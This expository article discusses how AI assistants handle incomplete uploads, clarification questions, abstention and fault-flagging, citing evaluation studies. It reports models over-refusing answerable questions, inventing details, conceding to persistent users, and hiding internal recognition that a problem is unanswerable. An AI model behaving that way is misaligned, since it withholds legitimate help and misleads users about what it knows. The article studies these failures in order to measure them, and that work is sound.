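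| Cleaning charge in the house rules | 10% | $50 | $5 | No |
| Termination fee in an ordinary lease | 12% | $5,000 | $600 | Yes |
| Termination fee in an unusual lease | 40% | $5,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

A much better model wouldn't change the decision about the fee. At 99% accuracy, the expected loss would still be $50.

If the assistant gives an inferred figure, it has to label it as inferred. Otherwise the tenant will probably assume the $2,500 comes from her lease and see no reason to look for the missing pages. She might also quote the figure to the landlord or paste the assistant's summary into another chat, where it would look like a term of the lease.

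Arbel and Hoffman propose a similar safeguard for courts, which would require anyone who offers a model's prediction as evidence to disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the settings so that the other side could test it. The tenant needs only one sentence: "My best guess is $2,500, because Florida caps this kind of fee at two months' rent, but the amount isn't in the pages you sent." The assistant should say that the figure is a guess wherever it uses it, including in any letter it drafts for her.

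### How often models ask

Current models rarely ask for missing information unless prompted to. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. The researchers then built a test by removing information from complete requests. For example, a request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the vague requests.

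Telling a model to ask more isn't enough. The researchers tried a prompt that encouraged questions on Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, and compared it with a training method they call DialogGRPO:

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked when the request was vague | Asked when the request was complete |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| After DialogGRPO training | 91.2% | 5.2% |

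With the prompt, the model asked questions almost as often when it had everything it needed as when it didn't. For DialogGRPO, the researchers mapped out possible questions and a simulated user's replies in advance. They then rewarded the model for the information each question recovered and for how complete an answer it led to. The simulated user always cooperated, so the benefit with real people is probably smaller.

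Models do much better when the task makes clear which facts matter. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) gave models Minnesota's rules on which incidents hospitals must report, along with descriptions of incidents. At each step, the model could ask for a fact or give a verdict. Some descriptions lacked a fact that would decide the verdict.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had asked about fewer than 4% of the vague requests, scored 88.2 out of 100 at recognizing when it needed to ask. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 83.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 82.2. These are F1 scores, so both needless and missed questions lower them. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that developers should give an assistant a list of the facts that decide common questions and an explicit option to ask.

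Some incidents had no clear verdict even with all the facts, because the rules were ambiguous. The model was supposed to refer these to a person. GPT-5.5 scored 79.7 at recognizing them and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.1.

A document may also make a model less likely to ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized the majority of the ambiguous ones, although they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked only to answer, they requested clarification at most about 5% of the time, and less often when given relevant passages. If current models behave the same way, uploading nine pages of a twelve-page document could make an assistant less likely to ask about the missing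 three.

### How often models decline

Supplying text similarly makes a model less likely to decline. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all questions when it had no supporting text, but only 18.6% when it had some.

"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" defines a text as sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. When the text was insufficient, leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, often because they already knew the answer or had only a few options to guess from. An assistant that always declined in such cases would lose those correct answers. Using both a sufficiency check and the model's own confidence to decide when to answer worked better, raising the share of its answers that were correct by 2–10%. But the questions were about public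 facts, and a model is unlikely to have memorized a private document such as a tenant's lease.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on questions they shouldn't answer definitively. In one example, a dog's prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than versions without it. They sometimes gave a definite answer even after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem has no solution but fail to tell the user.

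These models are old, but later tests have found similar problems. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an option. Even the better models chose it in fewer than 40% of cases.

A model that often declines to answer isn't necessarily good at noticing missing information. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models declined between 0% and 63% of questions when the correct answer was among the options. Removing the correct answer raised the rate by only about five percentage points on average. Training can also make a model too cautious, as TIDE did when the images were correct.

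OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. One of its categories covers cases that need more context. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench questions to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The summaries scored 35.2% in this category and 62.0% on emergency referrals. But the scores measure how accurate and complete the answers were, not whether they included a request for more information.

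*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested how models respond to incomplete input by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. Four models answered, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In a sample of 50 replies, AI judges found that 66% to 84% handled the missing information appropriately, while two independent clinicians found that 52% and 70% did. The sample is small, and 14 of its 33 distinct prompts were still answerable after the cut, but the stricter clinician's figure is still a reason to be wary of high scores from AI judges.

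### A dangerously high potassium result

A patient uploads a laboratory report with a potassium level of 6.9 mmol/L and a comment that the sample was hemolyzed, meaning that red blood cells in it had burst. The patient feels fine and asks whether the number is a mistake.

A high potassium result might be false, because burst cells release potassium into the sample, but the patient's potassium could also really be high. Normal levels are roughly 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L, and doctors generally treat 6.5 or more as an emergency because it can cause a fatal heart rhythm, sometimes without earlier symptoms.

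The patient should go to an emergency department immediately for a repeat blood test and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. A normal ECG doesn't rule out high potassium, so the patient needs both.

The assistant doesn't need to know whether the result is false before it gives this advice. If the result is real, the patient needs urgent treatment. If it is false, only another test can show that. The immediate next step is the same either way, so *p* is zero and there is nothing to gain by asking first. Waiting for an earlier report or a call back from the laboratory could delay urgent treatment.

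Advising an emergency visit makes sense even if the result is probably false. Suppose the result has a 20% chance of being real and the visit costs $2,000 in bills and lost time. The visit is worthwhile if it prevents a harm worth more than $10,000 (2,000 / 0.20), and a risk of sudden death easily exceeds that amount.

The assistant should still check the test date, which it can do without delaying the patient. If the test was three months ago, the assistant should ask whether anyone followed it up and, if not, tell the patient to contact a doctor the same day. It can mention any doubt about the digits or the name in the same reply as the warning. An assistant should verify a doubtful number before reassuring someone, but not delay an urgent warning to do so.

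A suitable answer would be: "Your report shows a potassium of 6.9, which is dangerously high if it's correct. The damaged sample may have raised the number, but there could still be a real problem. Go to an emergency department now and ask for a repeat potassium test and an ECG. Call an ambulance if you have chest pain, an irregular heartbeat, trouble breathing or severe weakness, or if you faint. Bring this report and a list of your medicines and supplements."

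Some blood pressure drugs, potassium supplements and kidney disease can raise potassium. Any of these makes it more likely that a high reading is real, but the emergency staff can ask about them once the patient arrives.

### Wording a conditional answer

A useful conditional answer names the assumption, what would change the answer and what to do next. For the tenant, the assistant could write:

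"If you signed an early-termination addendum, leaving now should cost at most $2,500. If you didn't, the landlord may claim up to $8,750, or less if someone else moves in. I'm assuming you haven't signed anything else about the lease since. Before you give notice, could you look for Addendum B, which may be on one of the three missing pages, and send me a photo of it?"

The tenant can act on every sentence of that answer. A generic warning such as "This document may be incomplete, and you should consult a professional" wouldn't tell her which page to look for or how much money depends on it. Suggesting a professional can still be useful if the assistant gives a reason. For example, if she can't find the addendum, the assistant could suggest asking a tenants' advice service whether the landlord's claim is valid without it.

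The assistant should put the condition next to the figure it affects. If the answer begins with "$2,500" and mentions the addendum three paragraphs later, a hurried reader may miss the addendum. When the possible answers lead to the same action, as with the potassium result, the assistant should state that action near the beginning and can keep the explanation short.

Developers can ask for this kind of answer in a prompt. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a prompt with instructions to ask focused questions when missing information could change the answer, and to give useful guidance under explicit assumptions where possible. Under the same prompt, the model must not invent facts about the patient and must keep essential qualifications even when the user wants a brief answer.

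According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, all four models tested scored higher with the prompt on HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. The improvement remained after adjusting for answer length, so longer answers don't fully explain it. The prompt also told the models to check for mistaken premises, which may account for some of the gain.

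If the tenant later sends Addendum B, the assistant should replace the conditional answer with a definite one. It might write, "You ticked the box accepting a fee of two months' rent and signed on the same day as the lease, so the fee is $2,500. The $8,750 figure no longer applies."

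## Measuring whether skepticism is set at the right level

An assistant that asks a tenant for a missing Addendum B has done well only if it wouldn't ask the same of a tenant whose lease is complete. A test that contains only faulty documents can't measure this, because an assistant that doubts every document would get the top score.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) counts how many of 100 planted errors AI reviewers find in research papers, but acknowledges that it can't measure false alarms. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) shows that a score counting only one kind of error can mislead. In 69 cases with a real weather alert, one version of an assistant never gave false reassurance, because it always replied by asking what the user was preparing for. It also never gave guidance about the location, so the researchers left its perfect score out of their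 comparison.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) altered passages so that some no longer supported an answer. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered.

### Building a test set

A developer can build a fairer test from a single complete lease. The starting point is a faulty copy with one known fault, such as the missing last three pages, and a question that depends on them. The developer then adds sound items that an overly suspicious assistant would get wrong:

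| Upload | Question | Correct response | Bad habit it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages 1–9 of the twelve-page lease | What would it cost to leave early? | Points out that Addendum B is missing | Trusting every document |
| All twelve pages | What would it cost to leave early? | Answers from Addendum B | Doubting every lease |
| Pages 1–9 again | What is the monthly rent? | Gives the rent | Doubting every incomplete file, whatever the question |
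| A complete lease whose addendum restarts its page numbers at 1 | What would it cost to leave early? | Answers from the addendum | Treating any odd page number as a gap |

The complete lease in the second row is identical to the faulty copy except for the fault. If the assistant raises the same doubt about both, it isn't responding to the fault. The document in the last row is sound but looks suspicious. *RefusalBench* includes similar items, in which a competent model should resolve a slight uncertainty and then answer.

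The faults should also vary in how obvious they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in scientific papers at three levels of severity. A subtle error might change the second decimal of a number in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. Detection generally rose with severity, so a test with only blatant errors would overstate a reviewer's ability. The study spread 12 errors across three copies of each paper and kept a fourth copy clean to measure false alarms.

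The supposedly sound document in a test pair may have faults of its own. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found none that was clearly false. In 22 cases the model had found a different, real error, two were labeling mistakes, and one was unclear. A person should therefore review unexpected flags before counting them as false alarms. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) suggests first having software search the document for any words the assistant quotes.

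Finally, the test should score the reason for each flag and count the flag as a catch only if the reason is right. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-4o rarely failed to refuse, but it identified the right kind of flaw only 54.1% of the time.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, counted an error in a financial document as found only if the model quoted the right sentence and named the right type of error. On general errors, such as impossible dates, GPT-4o, now an old model, found 79% and human reviewers found 61%. But only 39% of GPT-4o's reports were correct, compared with 83% of the human reports. A test that measured only the share of errors found would have ranked GPT-4o above the human reviewers.

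### A test with 48 replaced internet standards

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, from November 2026, applies this design to one fault, citing a document that a newer one has replaced. Some systems use a second model, called an LLM judge, to check answers before the user sees them. The judge may receive a record of which documents have been replaced. The researchers tested what happens when that record has gaps.

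They used 48 replacements from the official index of internet standards and related documents published by the Internet Engineering Task Force. The index states which document replaced which, so the researchers didn't have to decide the correct answers themselves. Each test item asked which document covered a topic on a certain date, and gave an answer for the judge to check:

| Item | What the answer cites | Is the answer correct? |
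|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, for a date after its replacement | No |
| Ordinary control | The new document, for the same date | Yes |
| Date control | The old document, for a date before the new one existed | Yes |
| Decoy | A different old document that a newer one updated but didn't replace | Yes |

The fault and the date control differ only in the date. In a pilot, the model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults but also objected to 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was mostly objecting to old documents. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to five.

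The four other judges tested in the main study rarely made this mistake. They saw the title, date and abstract of both documents, but neither abstract announced the replacement. With a complete record, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. This result is weak evidence about the judges, because a simple lookup in the record would have caught all 48.

The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught, and how many of the 48 decoys it wrongly flagged:

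| Judge | Faults caught: no record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with warning | Decoys flagged: no record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

Every judge caught fewer faults with the incomplete record than with no record, even though it could still read both abstracts. The judges usually passed the faulty answer without comment. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't bring the number of caught faults back up. An assistant that receives an incomplete list of lease amendments could make the same mistake, even if the newer amendment is in the same upload.

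The reply format may partly explain why the judges didn't mention the faults. When the researchers let them report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults. None of the other three judges did so for more than three faults.

### What the warnings restored

Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. Labeling the record an "unverified note" had a similar effect on those three, but neither change helped Gemma much. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but not for Claude, which had lost only eight catches.

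The false alarms on decoys came back too. The record was correct about every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts each time would have had no good reason to flag more of them. The warning seems to have made the judges set the record aside and rely on the texts again, repeating their earlier mistakes. Without a record, they seem to have treated resemblance as a sign that the newer document had replaced the older one, since every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document.

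Scoring objections by their reason revealed these patterns. With no record, Claude objected to 19 of the 48 ordinary controls and Gemini to 22, but neither objected that a document was out of date. Counting every objection as a false alarm would have made both judges look far worse at this task than they were.

The study is small. Repeating the main comparison with a second random set of 24 missing replacements produced the same drop, but the two sets share 12, so the result rests on 36 replacements. Gaps in real records are probably less random, such as when the most recent amendments are missing. The decoys were also an imperfect match for the replacements, because updates, unlike replacements, don't usually repeat much of the old document's abstract. Some of the flagged decoys were new versions of a protocol, which a reader might reasonably prefer to cite.

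The resemblance between old and new standards also limits what we can conclude about leases from the study. A one-page lease amendment may look nothing like the lease it changes, so judges might catch fewer faults from the texts alone. The finding most likely to generalize is that a judge can perform well with a complete record and badly with an incomplete one. Developers can test this with their own documents.

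### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

When a new prompt raises both catches and false alarms, the assistant may simply have become quicker to object. Signal detection theory, a method widely used in psychology, separates two causes. Discrimination, written *d′*, is how well the assistant distinguishes faulty documents from sound ones. The threshold, *c*, is how much suspicion it needs before it raises a flag:

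*d′* = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −0.84 for 20%. An assistant with a 90% catch rate and a 20% false-alarm rate therefore has a *d′* of 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and a *c* of −0.22. A lower *c* means the assistant flags more readily.

The table shows the catch rates that such an assistant could reach at other thresholds, alongside one with better discrimination:

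| False-alarm rate | Catch rate when *d′* = 2.12 | Catch rate when *d′* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 53% | 83% |
| 5% | 68% | 91% |
| 10% | 80% | 96% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% |

Changing the threshold moves an assistant up or down within a column. An assistant moves to the column on the right, where it catches more faults for the same number of false alarms, only if it gets better at telling faulty documents from sound ones. The formulas assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which is only approximately true of real models.

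Prompts seem to change the threshold (*c*) more than discrimination (*d′*). Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests. The average *c* was 0.302 with prompts that emphasized refusing and 0.553 with prompts that emphasized answering, and all 13 models shifted in the same direction. More explicit instructions, with a default for uncertain cases, lowered *c* from 0.506 to 0.363 but left *d′* almost unchanged, at 2.36 and 2.41.

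Refusing unsafe requests is a different task from doubting documents, and the three most advanced models answered at most 30 requests each. But a developer who adds "be skeptical of uploaded documents" to a prompt should expect something similar until a test shows otherwise.

Pressure from a user can also move a model's threshold for conceding. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often models gave way to users who disagreed with them. When a user simply disagreed, GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded 40% of the time if the user was right and 3% if the user was wrong. When the user persisted, the figures rose to 83% and 21%. Its *d′*, a measure of how well it distinguished right users from wrong ones, barely changed, from 1.63 to 1.72, so persistence mostly made the model more willing to concede.

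Moving the threshold can still be worthwhile. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), three models became more lenient when shown an earlier round of checking and repair. Their catch rates fell by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points and their false-alarm rates by 2.8 to 6.5 points, with no detectable gain in discrimination. The change was an improvement because most of the original false alarms described errors the models had made up.

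The right remedy depends on which problem an assistant has. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models with nearly equal accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, at deciding when to use a tool. One rarely used the tool and the other used it far too often, so they needed opposite corrections. The researchers could shift a model's threshold by adjusting its internal activity, without a significant change in discrimination. Training on correct answers improved discrimination but also moved the threshold.

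Another way to set the assistant's threshold for skepticism is to tell it how common faults are, but it may adjust too much or too little. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that models without post-training adjusted too little to a stated base rate. Some post-trained models adjusted too much, by an amount that depended on the wording.

### Choosing between two assistants

Suppose a developer tests two assistants on 1,000 uploads, of which 30 are faulty:

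| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty uploads caught | 27 (90%) | 18 (60%) |
| Faulty uploads missed | 3 | 12 |
| Sound uploads wrongly flagged | 194 (20%) | 19 (2%) |
| *d′* | 2.12 | 2.32 |

B is slightly better at telling faulty uploads from sound ones, but with only 30 faulty uploads the difference could easily be chance. The two differ mainly in their threshold for flagging an upload. A catches nine more faults than B but raises 175 more false alarms, so A is better only if missing a fault is more than about 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm (175 / 9 = 19.4).

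A patient might ask whether a set of blood tests is normal when the page with the potassium result is missing. A miss could delay urgent treatment, while a false alarm might mean spending two minutes on the hospital's website. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, A is the better choice.

In a routine use, an office might have the assistant check expense receipts. If a missed fault costs $20 to correct later and a false alarm takes $4 of someone's time, a miss is only five times as bad. The table gives the total cost of each option, counted in false alarms:

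| Option | Receipts: a miss costs 5 false alarms | Blood tests: a miss costs 100 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 209 | 494 |
| Assistant B | 79 | 1,219 |
| Flag nothing | 150 | 3,000 |
| Flag everything | 970 | 970 |

For the receipts, A is worse than having no checker. The last two rows are worth including in any such comparison. Medical researchers likewise include "treat all" and "treat none" in their comparisons, as in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*.

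People may find it easier to say how likely a fault must be before they would want a warning. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* shows how to convert that probability into a ratio of harms, using the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy (0.80 / 0.20). Likewise, someone who wants a warning about any upload with at least a 5% chance of a fault is treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which is almost exactly the ratio at which A and B are equal.

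A medical use doesn't automatically favor A. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* covers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample for further examination. At 30%, a missed cancer counts as only 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. False alarms can also be dangerous, because a patient may ignore a genuine potassium result of 6.9 mmol/L if the assistant doubts it.

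The better choice also depends on the base rate, the share of uploads that are faulty. If 300 of the 1,000 uploads were faulty and both assistants kept the same rates, A would catch 90 more faults than B and raise only about 126 more false alarms. A would then be better whenever a miss did more than 1.4 times as much harm as a false alarm. A developer who tests on a set with many faulty documents could therefore choose A for an office where almost every receipt is sound and B might work better.

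### Tests that score answering and restraint together

Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025), in *Expect the Unexpected*, introduced FailSafeQA, a test based on 220 examples from the annual reports of US companies. It gives each model two scores. Robustness is the share of examples in which the model answers well every time, even when the question is misspelled, incomplete or worded by a non-expert, or when the document contains simulated scanning errors. Context grounding is how often the model properly declines to answer when the document is missing or irrelevant.

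A third score combines robustness (R) and context grounding (G):

Compliance = (1 + β²) × R × G / (β² × G + R)

A model that always declines has an R of zero, and one that always answers has a G of zero, so both get a compliance score of zero. The researchers set β to 0.5, which gives more weight to declining properly. The table shows four of the 24 models, all of which are now out of date:

| Model | Robustness | Context grounding | Compliance |
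|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Palmyra-Fin-128k-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The most robust model, o3-mini, made up information in 41% of cases where it should have declined. Models were more likely to invent details when asked to write something than when asked a question. For o3-mini, grounding fell from 0.63 on questions to 0.27 on writing tasks. A tenant who asks for a letter to her landlord may therefore be more likely to get invented details than one who asks what the lease says.

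The top model comes from Writer, which employs the researchers, though anyone can rerun the test. Choosing β also means judging how bad each error is, so a developer should set it for the intended use.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) comes close to this approach. It tests 27 models on 700 answerable questions about the video game Minecraft and 300 about features added after the available documents were written. It separately measures how often a model responds that it lacks the answer, how often it attempts the answerable questions, and how accurate its answers are.

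It also distinguishes "I don't know" from an unfounded denial. When asked about copper horse armor, a recent addition, one model replied that no such item existed. An assistant makes the same mistake if it tells the tenant that her lease has no early-termination fee when the fee may be on a missing page.

Searching the documents once made almost every model better at admitting that it lacked the answer. Letting the models search up to two more times usually undid some of that gain, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen this small improvement and missed that the models had become worse at admitting when they lacked the answer.

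### Several turns, mixed faults and real users

FailSafeQA and *DeclineCraft* score answers to individual questions, so they don't test what an assistant does after the user replies. For example, an assistant might ask a tenant whether pages are missing from a lease, and the tenant might reply, "No, that's the whole lease." A test should include one case where this reply is true and one where it is false. The assistant should drop its doubt in the first case and point to the footer that reads "9 of 12" in the second.

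Real uploads can also have several faults at once, such as a missing page and a misread rent. The documents in He and colleagues' test contain about four errors each, but all are in the text, such as contradictions and wrong terms. The number of files may matter as well. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, detection worked reasonably well with one to ten documents but collapsed with 48. The model had to fetch each document from a web address, so it may have failed to open some.

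None of these scores measures whether a warning helps the person who receives it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of user studies, distinguishes between skepticism, verification and reliance. A tenant may doubt an answer without looking for the missing page, or look for it and still rely on the wrong figure.

In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people saw live warnings about risks in AI answers. They rated 80% of the warnings about relying on AI for health or legal matters as helpful, and reported checking important or questionable claims more often. But most of the recorded conversations continued without an explicit response to the warning, and direct scrutiny of the answers didn't increase significantly.

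*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people less likely to notice errors when checking data that an AI had extracted from documents.

User behavior could reverse the choice between A and B. About one in eight of A's warnings is correct, compared with about half of B's, so users may learn to ignore A. If they acted on 40% of A's correct warnings and 80% of B's, they would fix about 11 faults with A and about 14 with B. A trial with real users should therefore record both whether the assistant asked for the missing pages and whether the tenant found them.
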